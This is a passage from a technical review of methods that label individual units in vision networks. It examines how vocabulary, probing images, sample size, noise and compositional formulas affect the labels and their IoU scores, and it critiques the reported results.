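This affects the comparison that Bau and colleagues made in 2020, in which parts outnumbered whole objects in the kitchen generator but not in the scene classifier. Both networks had the same vocabulary and threshold, so the halves alone can't explain the difference, but differences between the images might. The same large objects recur in every kitchen, while any one object covers a much smaller share of the pixels in photographs of 365 kinds of scene. If an object covers only 1% of the pixels, the activation mask can cover all of it, and the whole object then matches the mask better than half of it does. The generator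 may really build objects from parts, but the finding would be stronger if most of its part units matched named parts rather than halves.

### Letting users write the list

La Rosa and Gilpin replace the fixed list with one the user writes. The user can divide the list into subsets, for example one for species of birds and another for parts of birds. For each subset, CAT-Seg, a segmentation model that accepts words as input, assigns every pixel of every probing image to the most likely word. This gives one concept mask per word. The method then sorts each unit's activations into five ranges and, for each range, looks for the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU. Afterwards, the user can change the list and regenerate the masks for only the subsets that changed.

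La Rosa and Gilpin tested what is lost when masks come from a model instead of people. They twice labelled the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, once with human masks and once with masks from CAT-Seg, using the same photographs and concept vocabulary.

| Activation range | IoU with human masks | IoU with CAT-Seg masks | Concepts shared by the two sets of explanations |
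|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

(For the third range, the main results give 0.130 for CAT-Seg, but this row repeats the one for the second range. The value here is from the appendix.)

La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that explanation quality doesn't fall significantly with model-drawn masks. The IoU scores support this in the sense that units align about as well with these masks as with human-drawn ones. But each explanation is scored on the same masks used to produce it, so if CAT-Seg often labels one object as another, a unit can get a high score for the wrong word.

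The last column is more worrying for anyone relying on a particular label. The highest range is closest to what Network Dissection measures, and 44% of the concepts there changed even though the units, photographs and words stayed the same. The high agreement in the lowest range is less informative, because the search tends to return the same default formulas when it finds no real match.

Many of the changes are small. One unit's label went from "cdplayer" to "videoplayer", and La Rosa and Gilpin think both words probably refer to the same objects. They also used WordNet, a database of relations between words, to look for broader terms that would cover both labels, and they checked how often the two concepts appear in the same images. They attribute the changes in 12% of all concepts to differences in how finely the masks divide things, such as "mountain" and "hill". Another 17% involve concepts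 that appear together in more than half of the relevant images. For the remaining 19%, the concepts seldom or never appear together, so a choice between near-synonyms can't explain these labels. In some cases CAT-Seg made a mistake, such as marking vertical tanks as arcade machines.

The advantage of an open list is clearer for a network with a specialised task. La Rosa and Gilpin examined 2,048 units in a bird species classifier. When they used an existing set of annotated scenes, the best matches included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. A segmentation model with a fixed list did no better on photographs of birds, because every explanation included "bird". With a list of species, colours, shapes and parts, the average IoU in the highest range rose from 0.029 to 0.077. People also rated these explanations more relevant to the task (4.30 out of 5, compared with 2.59).

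La Rosa and Gilpin took the bird vocabulary from the categories in the dataset's annotations and revised it several times. A user who doesn't know what a network might have learned would find it harder to write a vocabulary like this.

Revising the concept list can also fix a nearest-word label. One unit in the scene classifier seemed to respond to shop windows, but the original list lacked that concept, so the method labelled it "trade name". After La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing words, the explanation included them and its IoU rose. They argue that users can't force a wrong label this way, because the search discards any word that matches less well. This is a reasonable defence against obvious errors, but a longer list also makes chance matches more likely, and the user chooses the new words after looking at the unit's activity. Scoring the revised explanation on new images would be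 a better test.

CAT-Seg must assign every pixel to a word on its list, so an object that isn't listed becomes part of the mask for another word. A missing word can therefore make the labels less reliable for units that have nothing to do with it. Adding generic entries such as "background" helps only if the model's training prepared it for them. Problems also arise when two words fit the same object. If "animal" and "cat" are in one subset, the model must label every cat as one or the other, and which it uses depends on its training.

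An open-vocabulary model accepts any word, but it may not be able to find what the word refers to. La Rosa and Gilpin also tested OpenSeed, another open-vocabulary model, which had the same training images and image network as their fixed-list model. In the highest range, the two models had almost identical IoU scores on the scene classifier, 0.064 and 0.065. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that both models mark the same regions and may only name them differently. Patterns are especially difficult because these models learn from phrases such as "a photo of a" followed by an object. A user could add "white letterbox bars" or "horizontal lines" to the list, but the masks might be useless.

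### Generating new words

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a user to think of the words. The method starts with the 1,000 class names of ImageNet, finds the five whose photographs activate a unit most, and adds five random names for variety. A language model takes these names and their scores and generates a new concept. An image generator then makes five pictures of the concept, and the unit's average activation on them is the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model generates one more concept that summarises the best three, and the highest-scoring concept of all becomes the label.

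For one unit in a scene classifier, the best word on the starting list was "pool table", with a score of 0.88, followed by "dumbbell" and "barbell". In the third round, the language model generated "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and became the label. Across the networks that Zaigrajew and colleagues tested, an average of 25% of the final labels were not on the starting list. Cutting that list to a tenth of the ImageNet names lowered the results on their main benchmark by only 0.06 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised the share of new words to as much as 58%.

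LINE needs no masks, but it uses only one activation value per image, so it can't show whether the weightlifting unit responds to the weights, the person or the gym. The score is also highest for whatever excites the unit most, and it doesn't measure how much of the unit's other activity the label leaves out.

The image generator is a new source of error, because a correct concept gets a low score if the generator can't draw it. Zaigrajew and colleagues saw this with abstract suggestions such as "weighted axis", and they expect similar trouble with medical and satellite images. Their prompt always begins with "A realistic photo of a", which is as awkward for patterns as the phrases used to train segmentation models.

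The generator also complicates the evaluation. The main benchmark, CoSy, generates pictures of a label and estimates the probability that one of them activates the unit more than an ordinary photograph does. LINE averaged 0.95 on this measure, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. But CoSy and LINE used the same generator, so a quirk in its pictures could help a label in both the search and the test. When Zaigrajew and colleagues used a different generator for the search, LINE's average fell to 0.93, so the shared generator explains only a small part of its lead.

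A test without generated pictures gives much weaker support for the new words. A separate model of images and text uses the label to predict how strongly each real photograph should activate the unit, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. LINE averaged 0.047. The best word from the starting scoreboard, which includes no new words, averaged 0.045 and did better than LINE in three of the six networks. The search finds words whose generated pictures activate a unit more strongly, but these words are hardly better at predicting its activity on real photographs. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to their choice of score, which they designed to fit CoSy, and suggest that a search aimed at correlation might produce more useful labels.

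## The choice and number of probing images

Network Dissection uses the probing images twice, to set a unit's activation threshold and to compute its IoU with each concept, so a different set of images can change the label at either step. Researchers rarely have much choice of image set. La Rosa and Gilpin point out that few sets have outlines for every concept, because people must draw the outlines by hand.

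### Why different images give different labels

The top 0.5% of a unit's values count as active, whatever the images show. Suppose a unit's values are about 10 on buses, 6 on tents and below 3 on everything else. In a collection of street photographs, buses cover 0.4% of the pixels and there are no tents. The bus pixels are all in the top 0.5%, so the IoU for "bus" is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. In a collection of campsite photographs without buses, where tents cover 0.4% of the pixels, the IoU for "tent" is also 0.8. Each label fits the images it came from, but a researcher who used only one of the collections would not see that the unit responds to both buses and tents.

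A concept's frequency in the probing images also matters, because it limits the IoU. A unit could therefore respond to boats the same way in two collections but get the label "boat" in only one.

### One network, two collections

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much the choice of probing images matters. They used Network Dissection to label the units of a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes, once with ADE20K (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets come from Broden and have labels for objects and parts.

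In the layer they examined, 123 units had an IoU above 0.04 on both collections. Ramaswamy and colleagues judged that 69 of these got very different labels. (That count is from the appendix, which lists every unit. The main text gives 60.) These are some of the units:

| Unit | Label on ADE20K | IoU | Label on Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 37 | boat | 0.043 | boat | 0.213 |
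| 445 | car | 0.201 | car | 0.093 |
| 173 | car | 0.052 | bus | 0.099 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV monitor | 0.086 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |

Even when the label stays the same, the score can change a lot. Unit 37 is a clear boat detector on Pascal but barely passes the cut-off on ADE20K. IoU depends on both the unit and the image collection, so scores from different collections aren't comparable.

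The count of 69 probably overstates the disagreement somewhat. It includes units such as 173, which may simply respond to vehicles. The two collections also have different lists of labels, so the experiment changes the vocabulary along with the images. But neither explains why one unit is labeled "pool table" on one collection and "horse" on the other.

One possible explanation is that these units respond to several unrelated things, and each collection shows only some of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by computing each unit's IoU for both labels on both collections. Only 7 of the 69 units had an IoU above 0.04 for both concepts on the same collection, so they concluded that this explanation does not account for the different labels.

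Many of the low scores in this test may come from differences in label names, which makes the test weaker than it looks. For 18 of the 69 units, the Pascal label is "bus", "airplane" or "train", and that label always scores 0.0 on ADE20K. Elsewhere in the same results, the ADE20K labels for these objects are "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train". A unit that responds to buses would score 0 for "bus" on ADE20K if no pixel there has that label. The zeros therefore don't show that the units fail to respond to these objects in ADE20K's photographs.

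Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is a difference in what the collections show. Dogs have a base rate of 12.0% in Pascal and 0.5% in ADE20K. The bedrooms in Pascal tend to be close views of a person or an animal on a bed, whereas ADE20K shows whole rooms. The effect extends beyond single units. For 32 concepts, they looked for the direction in a layer's activations that best predicts the concept. The directions found with the two collections had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, although each predicted its concept well.

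Language models show the same effect. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) describes a neuron that responded most strongly to sentences about the meaning of songs in one text collection and to sentences about dated historical events in another.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing images that resemble the network's training images. To measure this resemblance, they retrained only the network's final layer on ADE20K and on Pascal, with the network's own scene predictions as the target. The retrained network matched the original predictions 75.7% of the time with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal, so ADE20K is closer to the training images but still quite different. La Rosa and Gilpin examined a more extreme mismatch, a bird classifier probed with scene photographs, in which one unit was labeled "pool table".

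Probing images similar to the network's training images are a sensible default for describing what a unit does in ordinary use. But they can't show whether the unit's label also holds on unfamiliar images, which matters to a user who wants to know how the network will behave on them. A segmentation model makes it easier to try several collections of images, provided they are close enough to the segmentation model's own training images for its masks to be reliable.

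Annotation errors may add to the differences between collections. *Hide and Seek* (2026) shows random samples of images labeled with various concepts in a repackaged version of Broden, to illustrate that the labels are unreliable. That version consists of image crops, so some errors may come from the cropping rather than from Broden's original outlines.

### The strongest images and the rest

A unit's label can also change with the number of images examined from the same collection. For example, people labeled a living-room unit in *GAN Dissection* "sofa" after seeing its top 20 images, while the automatic method used 1,000 images and labeled it "ceiling".

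Both labels describe part of the unit's activity. The top 20 images are only 2% of the sample, so they can't show what the unit does in the other 98%. Ceilings also appear in many pictures of living rooms and take up a lot of space, so they have an advantage when the method counts pixels across the whole sample. Such disagreement was rare in that layer. Raters rejected only five of the 154 automatic labels that Bau and colleagues checked, but in all five, the top 20 images suggested one concept and the larger sample another.

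A person who checks labels by looking at top images will therefore tend to reject a label like "ceiling", even if it describes more of the unit's activity. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) proposes choosing the images for raters by importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then corrects the average for their overrepresentation. This reduced the labelling cost by a factor of about 30 compared with ordinary random sampling, which makes it more practical to check a label against a unit's whole range of activity.

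### Small random noise

Some labels change even when the images look the same. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added random noise to every image in Broden and relabelled the units of a VGG-16 scene classifier. The noise was normally distributed, and the table gives its standard deviation for pixel values between 0 and 1. The images looked unchanged even at a standard deviation of 0.05.

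| Layer | Labels changed, noise 0.01 | Noise 0.02 | Noise 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer of the third block | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Last layer of the fourth block | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.1% |
| Last layer of the fifth block | 0.8% | 5.9% | 17.8% |

The last row matters most, because researchers usually look for object detectors in this layer. The type of noise matters too. With Bernoulli noise, which takes only two values, 12.5% of the labels in this layer changed at 0.02 and 41.6% at 0.05. (Srivastava and colleagues also report a figure of 28% at 0.02, but it is for MILAN, a method that describes units in sentences.)

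A label probably changes this easily when two concepts have almost the same IoU, so that a slight shift in the activations reverses their order. The percentages are shares of all 512 units in the layer, so they may include units whose best score is below the cut-off and whose labels nobody would report. Reported labels could therefore change less often.

### Do scene networks really have more detectors?

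Bau and colleagues found more unique detectors in networks trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, than in networks trained on ImageNet. Broden's own images may explain part of the gap. Its object labels come from ADE20K and Pascal, and by the counts Ramaswamy and colleagues give, about two thirds of the images from these two sources are from ADE20K, a collection of scenes. Broden would therefore contain many of the things that a network trained on Places has learned to recognise. A unit in an ImageNet network might respond to a particular kind of fish that hardly ever appears in Broden. The top 0.5% of its values would still count as active, but they would fall on whatever looks slightly like that fish. The unit would probably get no label and so be left out of the count, even if it detected the fish very well.

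This is an inference from how Broden was built, and no experiment here measures the size of the effect, but one result fits it. Bau and colleagues used the last convolutional layers of several networks to recognise 40 kinds of human action. The ResNet trained on ImageNet did best, although it had fewer unique object detectors than the ResNet trained on Places. It may have learned useful concepts that Broden doesn't reveal. But a network can also recognise actions from combinations of units that have no individual meaning, so the result is only weak support.

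A better test would be to label both networks using photographs like those in ImageNet and a vocabulary that suits those photographs. If the gap shrank or reversed, part of it would be due to Broden. This objection applies less to the ranking of ResNet above VGG and AlexNet, because that ranking also holds among networks trained on the same images.

### How many images are enough

Even with a suitable kind of image, a small sample can give the wrong label by chance. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed this by treating labelling as the inverse of machine learning. In learning, we search for a network that matches a given human concept, such as "dog", on the training images, whereas in labelling we search for a concept that matches a given unit on the probing images. In both cases we choose the candidate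 that scores best on a sample, so we can end up with one that scores well only on that sample.

This lets Yan and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool from learning theory. They consider whole images, so on each image the unit is either active or inactive and the concept is either present or absent. If the unit is active or the concept is present on $n$ images, the IoU is the share of those $n$ images where both are true. By this inequality, a share estimated from $n$ independent observations is off by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

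The method compares many concepts, and the estimate could be wrong for any of them. To keep the total probability of an error below $\delta$, each of the $|C|$ concepts in the vocabulary gets an equal part of it, $\delta/|C|$. Solving for the error gives a bound that holds for all concepts at once with a probability of at least $1-\delta$:

$$\left|\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{sample}} - \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{true}}\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

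The true IoU here is what we would get from an unlimited supply of images of the same kind. For Broden's 1,197 concepts and 95% confidence, the logarithm is $\ln(2 \times 1197/0.05) \approx 10.8$. With $n = 1000$, the error can reach $\sqrt{10.8/2000} \approx 0.07$, which is more than the cut-off of 0.04.

| Images where the unit is active or the concept present | Largest error, one concept | Largest error, 1,197 concepts |
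|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.232 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.073 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| 54,000 | 0.006 | 0.010 |

Vocabulary size has a fairly small effect because it is inside the logarithm. With 20,000 concepts and 1,000 images, the bound would rise only from 0.073 to 0.082. Halving the error takes four times as many images. An error of 0.01 requires about 54,000 relevant images, while Broden has 63,305 images in total.

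The chosen concept's true IoU could be lower than the best concept's by up to twice the error in a single score, because the chosen concept's score may be too high by the full error and the best concept's too low by the same amount. With 1,000 relevant images, this gap could be as large as 0.15.

These figures are a worst case because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any share, including those near 0.5, where chance variation is greatest. For a share near 0.04, the standard error with 1,000 images is only about 0.006, so most estimates would be much closer to the truth than 0.07. Yan and colleagues also simulated the choice among 1,000 concepts, and the error fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the bound does.

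Network Dissection counts pixels rather than images, but this doesn't avoid the problem, because the pixels of one image aren't independent. If a unit fires on one part of a bus, it will probably fire on the neighbouring pixels too, so we learn little more from a thousand pixels on that bus than from a few. If we counted 1,000 pixels from each of 1,000 images as separate samples, $n$ would be a million and the bound would fall to 0.002, but that would overstate the evidence. The number of images is a safer guide to how much evidence there is, although the bound doesn't strictly apply to a score that adds up pixels.

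The bound also assumes that the probing images are a random sample of the images we care about, so it covers the error from having too few images but not the error from having the wrong kind. A hundred times as many ADE20K images would give a more precise IoU for "pool table" on similar images, but unit 239 might still be a horse unit on Pascal.

Different scores need different numbers of images. In a simulation with a concept present in only 0.1% of images, Yan and colleagues found that IoU was much more accurate than AUC with the same number of images. The most accurate score was plain accuracy, the share of images on which the unit and the concept agree. But a unit that never fires can score highly on plain accuracy, and it was not among the five scores that passed both NeuronEval tests.

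Other work on vision networks also finds that results become more consistent as the number of images grows. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) studies circuits, the sets of connections inside a network that matter for recognising a class. It extracts 20 circuits per class using samples of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 images, and measures how much the circuits overlap. The overlap grows with each increase in sample size.

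Large samples are easiest to get for image generators, which can make as many pictures as needed. *GAN Dissection* measured IoU on 1,000 pictures. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, sampled 50,000 pictures from a generator to match its units with those of other vision models. A segmentation model draws the masks for generated pictures, so adding more pictures takes computing time but no human labour.

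### A set of labels instead of one

Yan and colleagues also propose a method, Bootstrap Explanation, for measuring how much a particular label depends on the sample. It makes a new collection of the same size by drawing images at random from the original and putting each one back after drawing it, so some images appear several times and others not at all. The method then labels the unit using the new collection and repeats the process, 100 times in their experiments.

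Suppose 70 runs give the label "bus", 20 give "car", 6 give "truck" and 4 give other words. The method starts with the most common label and adds the next most common until the set accounts for at least 95 runs. Here the set is "bus", "car" and "truck".

Yan and colleagues prove a lower limit on the probability that such a set contains the correct concept. Call the set $S$, the correct concept $c^*$, the number of runs $K$, and the number of runs whose label is in the set $k(S)$. If each run picks a wrong concept with probability $p$, then

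$$P(c^* \in S) \ge \sum_{i=0}^{K-k(S)-1} \binom{K}{i} p^i (1-p)^{K-i}$$

If the set covers 95 of 100 runs, the right-hand side is the probability that at most four runs are wrong. This is 99.7% if $p$ is 0.01, 95% if $p$ is 0.02, and 44% if $p$ is 0.05. The formula is too conservative, because the correct concept can be missing from the set only if at least 95 runs were wrong, which is far less likely than at least five being wrong. When all 100 runs agree, the label is at its most stable, but the formula gives a guarantee of 0.

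The guarantee assumes that the correct concept is in the vocabulary and that its true score exceeds every other concept's by some margin $\Delta$. The first assumption fails for a unit that responds to "horizontal lines" when the vocabulary has only "crosswalk". $p$ depends on $\Delta$ because a run can pick the wrong concept only if sampling error is large enough to close the gap.

The required margin is large if we calculate $p$ from the worst-case bound. With 1,000 relevant images, $p = 0.02$ requires a margin of about 0.15. A concept's margin cannot exceed its IoU, so the airplane unit in VGG-16, with an IoU of 0.09, could not meet this requirement. Even $p = 0.5$ would require a margin of 0.13.

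Another problem is that the proof treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all draw on the same original images. If those images favour the wrong concept, most of the runs will produce the wrong label. The sets are therefore better evidence of how stable a label is than of whether it is correct.

Yan and colleagues applied the procedure to Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect on three networks. ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt-Base are convolutional. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and has no convolutional activation maps, so they made a map by arranging its values by patch. The table gives the average share of runs that produced a unit's most common label and the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of the runs.

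| Network | Network Dissection: most common label | Labels needed | CLIP-Dissect: most common label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

For ResNet-50, about one run in five gives a label other than the most common one, even though every run uses images from the same collection. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable than CLIP-Dissect on this network because it takes into account where in the image a unit is active.

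This advantage doesn't carry over to ConvNeXt, where a typical unit has about seven plausible labels and even the most common one appears in little more than a quarter of the runs. Publishing a single label for such a unit would be misleading. The labels may vary because no concept in Broden matches these units well, so many concepts have similar low scores and small changes decide which comes first. If so, applying the cut-off before the bootstrap would remove many of the unstable labels.

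The procedure takes little extra compute because the images have to pass through the network only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, 100 runs added about 30% to the running time. Researchers could therefore publish the share of runs that produced each label along with its IoU. They would still need to repeat the procedure on a second image collection, since a unit could be labeled "pool table" in all 100 runs on ADE20K and "horse" in all 100 on Pascal.

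## Units that respond to several concepts

Bau and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that one unit might detect several concepts, but Network Dissection keeps only the best match. One of their examples is a GoogLeNet unit that fires on both horses and dogs. The method labels the unit with the animal that has the higher IoU and leaves the other out of the results.

### What one label leaves out

Suppose a unit fires on exactly $k$ concepts, which are equally large and don't overlap. Each concept then lies entirely inside the activation mask and makes up $1/k$ of it, so

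$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{1}{k}$$

A unit that fires perfectly on horses and dogs has an IoU of 0.5 with each, if the two cover equal areas. A unit could respond equally to 24 unrelated concepts and still score above the 0.04 cut-off, so it would count as a detector of one of them. An IoU of 0.05 might come from a unit that responds equally to 20 concepts, or from one that fires only on part of a single concept covering 10% of the pixels.

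If the concepts differ in size, each concept's IoU is its share of the unit's active area. A unit with 60% of its active area on dogs and 40% on horses gets the label "dog", even if its values on horses are much higher, because the activation mask doesn't record how far a value exceeds the threshold.

The mask can also miss a weaker response entirely. In the earlier example, a unit has values of about 10 on buses and 6 on tents. Suppose that buses cover 0.6% of the pixels and tents 0.4%. The top 0.5% of values are then all on buses, which gives an IoU of 0.83 for "bus" and 0 for "tent". If the mask includes the top 1% instead, the scores are 0.6 and 0.4. The second response is now clear from the scores, but the published label is still "bus".

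Researchers could fix part of this problem by publishing every concept that scores above the cut-off, since the method already computes all the scores. This wouldn't reveal responses below the activation threshold.

### Combining units

Fong and Vedaldi approached the problem from the other side. They started with a concept and looked for a set of units that matches it. Their method, Net2Vec, computes each unit's activation mask with the usual top 0.5% threshold and then learns a weight $w_k$ for each unit in the layer:

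$$M(x; w) = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\right)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 where unit $k$ exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A pixel counts as showing the concept if that value is above ½. Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights on one set of images and measured the IoU on another.

A test on AlexNet compared combinations of units with the best single unit for each of 682 concepts. The combination did at least as well for 91.6% of the concepts in the first layer and 75.7% in the last convolutional layer. For some colours it scored up to four times as high. The single unit did better mostly for concepts with few training images and for objects that filled less than 1% of the picture. In the last convolutional layer, which has 256 units, performance peaked with combinations of 8 units for parts and materials,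 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

These IoU scores include only images that contain the concept, so a "dog" combination isn't penalized for firing on images without dogs. But Fong and Vedaldi also tested whether combinations could distinguish images with a concept from images without it. In the last convolutional layer, the combination equalled or beat the best single unit for 88.1% of concepts. Concepts therefore usually involve more than one unit, although a learned combination doesn't show that the network itself combines units this way.

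Fong and Vedaldi also found that about 15% of the units in the first layer were each the best match for at least 20 concepts. Some sharing is unavoidable in this count, because every concept has a best unit, even if the match is poor, and 682 concepts divided among 64 units is an average of 10.7 each. One unit in the last convolutional layer fires on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which a person might well regard as one concept.

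*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* shows what combinations can do about false alarms. The study covers a layer of 64 units in a scene classifier and uses one activation value per image. Its labels come from Concept Induction, which searches about two million classes derived from Wikipedia, so the results don't directly measure the reliability of IoU labels. Several units in this layer respond to skyscrapers:

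| Units that must all be active | Skyscraper images that activate them | Other images that activate them |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% |
| 22 and 54 | 97.2% | 47.4% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% |

Unit 22 alone is a poor sign of a skyscraper, because more than half of non-skyscraper images also activate it. Requiring three units to be active removes almost half of these false alarms and misses few skyscrapers. If the three units' false alarms were independent, about 20% of non-skyscraper images would activate all three. In fact 29% do, so the false alarms tend to occur on the same images.

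The study interprets its error margins too favourably. About 12.4% of images without a buffet activate the buffet unit above 20% of its maximum, and the study concludes that a detection at this level is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But the share of detections that are wrong also depends on how common buffets are. If one image in a hundred shows a buffet, there are at least 12 false detections for every correct one, so at least 92% of detections are wrong. The activation rates also vary with the source of the images. For the central-reservation unit, 85% of unrelated images from Google cause some activation, compared with 45% of those from ADE20K. For the buffet unit, the rates are 33% for Google and 40% for ADE20K.

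### Formulas instead of single words

Another remedy is to keep the single unit and make its label longer. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes units with logical formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The concept mask of "water OR river" contains every pixel marked as either, and adding "AND NOT blue" removes the blue ones. The formula then gets an IoU score the same way a single-word label does.

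There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas use a beam search:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of these with every concept in the vocabulary, using each operator.
3. Score the new formulas and keep the ten best.
4. Repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length.

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" used formulas that combine concepts to label the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, drawing on 1,105 concepts. The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single words to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. One unit's single-word label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula included pitches, courts and baseball fields, excluded football fields and railings, and had an IoU of 0.17. The unit seems to respond to sports fields in general, not specifically to bullrings.

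Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 40 of them (31%) were polysemantic, meaning they fired for at least some unrelated concepts. The other 88 fell into three groups. For 50 units, the words in the formula were clearly related, such as different kinds of tower. For 28, the words looked unrelated but the image regions had something in common. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" is the formula for a unit that detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. The remaining 10 detected narrower versions of a listed concept, such as water that isn't blue.

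These formulas still cover only the top 0.5% of values. La Rosa and colleagues extended the method to weaker responses with Clustered Compositional Explanations, which finds a separate formula for each of the five activation ranges described earlier. Five searches per unit would have been slow, so they first use the outlines of a formula's concepts to calculate the highest IoU it could reach, and skip the formula if that IoU is too low. On the usual top range, this shortcut reduced the average number of formulas that needed a full IoU calculation from 39,656 to 129 per unit.

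Looking at several ranges of activation can reveal responses that a single threshold hides. One unit's formulas involve windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels of activation. Another unit responds to streets at every level, but in more specific settings as its activation rises. La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of units to be polysemantic over the full range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found at the highest activations. They warn that these judgements are subjective.

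Beam search can miss the formula with the highest IoU. Suppose a unit fires only on yellow grass, which covers 0.5% of the pixels, while grass covers 10% and yellow 9%. "Grass AND yellow" would have an IoU of 1, but "grass" and "yellow" alone score 0.05 and 0.06. If ten other concepts, such as kinds of field, score higher, the search drops both words in its first step and may never try the combination. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces beam search with a method that always finds the formula with the highest IoU. The method calculates limits on the score to rule out whole groups of formulas without testing each one. This removes errors due to the search, but the formula it finds may still describe the unit poorly.

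### Does a longer formula describe the unit?

A higher IoU is weak evidence for a longer formula, because a search that includes all the shorter formulas can't end with a lower best score. The conditions for adding a term are also quite easy to meet. Suppose we extend a formula with "OR" and a new concept, and a share $r$ of the pixels this adds to the formula's mask are active. The IoU rises whenever

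$$r > \frac{\mathrm{IoU}}{1 + \mathrm{IoU}}$$

At the average single-word score of 0.059, a concept can join the formula even if the unit is active on only 5.6% of the concept's pixels. This is still about eleven times the unit's average activity rate of 0.5%, so terms for common concepts are unlikely to be pure chance. But they may reflect things that often appear near the unit's real target.

The condition is reversed for "AND NOT", so excluding a concept raises the IoU whenever the share of active pixels in the excluded region is below the same limit. At an IoU of 0.17, the limit is 14.5%. The sports-field unit could therefore be active on 10% of the football-field pixels, twenty times its average rate, and the search would still add "NOT football field". A reader would probably read the formula as meaning that the unit does not respond to football fields.

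In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the concepts excluded by NOT terms affect the units' activation. They took the images that activated each unit most and pasted a small patch showing the excluded concept into a corner. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.51 with these patches and 2.53 with random patches. In ResNet-50, it was 0.15 with both. The NOT terms therefore describe where the unit's activation mask and the annotations don't overlap, and give little indication of what would make the unit less active.

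Mu and Andreas also report that longer formulas are more distinctive. When labels are single concepts, only 42% of them belong to just one unit, and 15 units share the label "pool table". With three concepts, 97% of the formulas are unique, which they interpret as evidence that units are specialised. But 1,105 concepts and three operators give about 12 billion formulas of length three, and any small difference between two units' activity can change one of the terms. Almost all of the 512 units would therefore have different formulas even if many of them did much the same thing.

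The huge number of candidate formulas also makes sampling error worse. With 1,000 relevant images, the worst-case error bound from Yan and colleagues' analysis is 0.07 for 1,105 single concepts, 0.12 for formulas of length three, and 0.20 for length ten. Real errors are probably much smaller, but the average gain that Mu and Andreas report is only 0.04. They also scored the formulas on the same images they used for the search. Choosing the formula on half of the images and scoring it on the other half would be better.

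Results from untrained networks are another reason for caution. When La Rosa and colleagues applied their method to networks with random weights, it still returned formulas for every range, typically lists of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey". These are the default formulas mentioned earlier. In a trained ResNet-18, 93% of the formulas for the lowest range were of this kind, but none of those for the highest. Yet the lowest range had the best scores:

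| Labels | Average IoU | Active pixels that show the concept | Concept's pixels that are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words, top 0.5% | 0.05 | 14% | 15% |
| Formulas, top 0.5% | 0.08 | 15% | 18% |
| Formulas, highest range | 0.09 | 22% | 18% |
| Formulas, lowest range | 0.27 | 54% | 34% |

Two unrelated masks that cover 54% and 34% of the pixels would produce the same figures as the last row. The average IoU over all five ranges is 0.15, almost twice the score for ordinary formulas, but much of this gain comes from the ranges where the labels are least meaningful. In the top range, the formulas raise the share of active pixels that the label covers only from 14% to 15%.

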